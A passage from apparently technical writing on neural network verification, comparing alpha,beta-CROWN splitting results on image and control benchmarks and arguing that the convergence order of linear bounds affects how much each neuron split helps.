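| Image classifiers (CORA) | 784 or 3,072 | 21 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 3,072 | 0 | 127 |

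Splitting and α,β-CROWN's other refinements help a lot with five inputs but little on the CORA classifiers. The third row shows that splitting can still be useful in high dimension. That benchmark excludes the properties that CROWN proves, and α,β-CROWN still proved 127 of the remaining 200. Robust training evidently left few enough troublesome neurons for splitting to handle.

Convergence order affects how much each cut helps. With second-order convergence, halving a neuron's interval reduces its error by a factor of about four, and the table of gaps shows nearly this reduction on intervals as wide as 2. A line rule with a fixed slope would eventually gain only a factor of two. If six neurons dominate the error and the loop cuts each of them twice, their contribution falls to roughly a sixteenth of its original size with second-order lines and a quarter with first-order ones. The difference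 therefore matters after only twelve cuts.

Convergence order also matters more in longer runs. On problems with few inputs, verifiers process far more than a few thousand boxes. On the six-input quadrotor, the second-order bound reduced the number of branches by nearly four million, although this is far less than the reduction predicted for a uniform grid.

Shi and colleagues varied the choice of neuron and the cut points but kept the line rule fixed, so their ablations cannot separate the effect of convergence order from that of the constants. A direct test would run the same neuron-splitting loop on a tanh network twice, once with lines that adapt to each shorter interval and once with slopes frozen at their initial values. For image networks, the evidence so far favours looking for improvements in the initial bound and the choice of neuron, but it does not show that a first-order rule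 would do as well.
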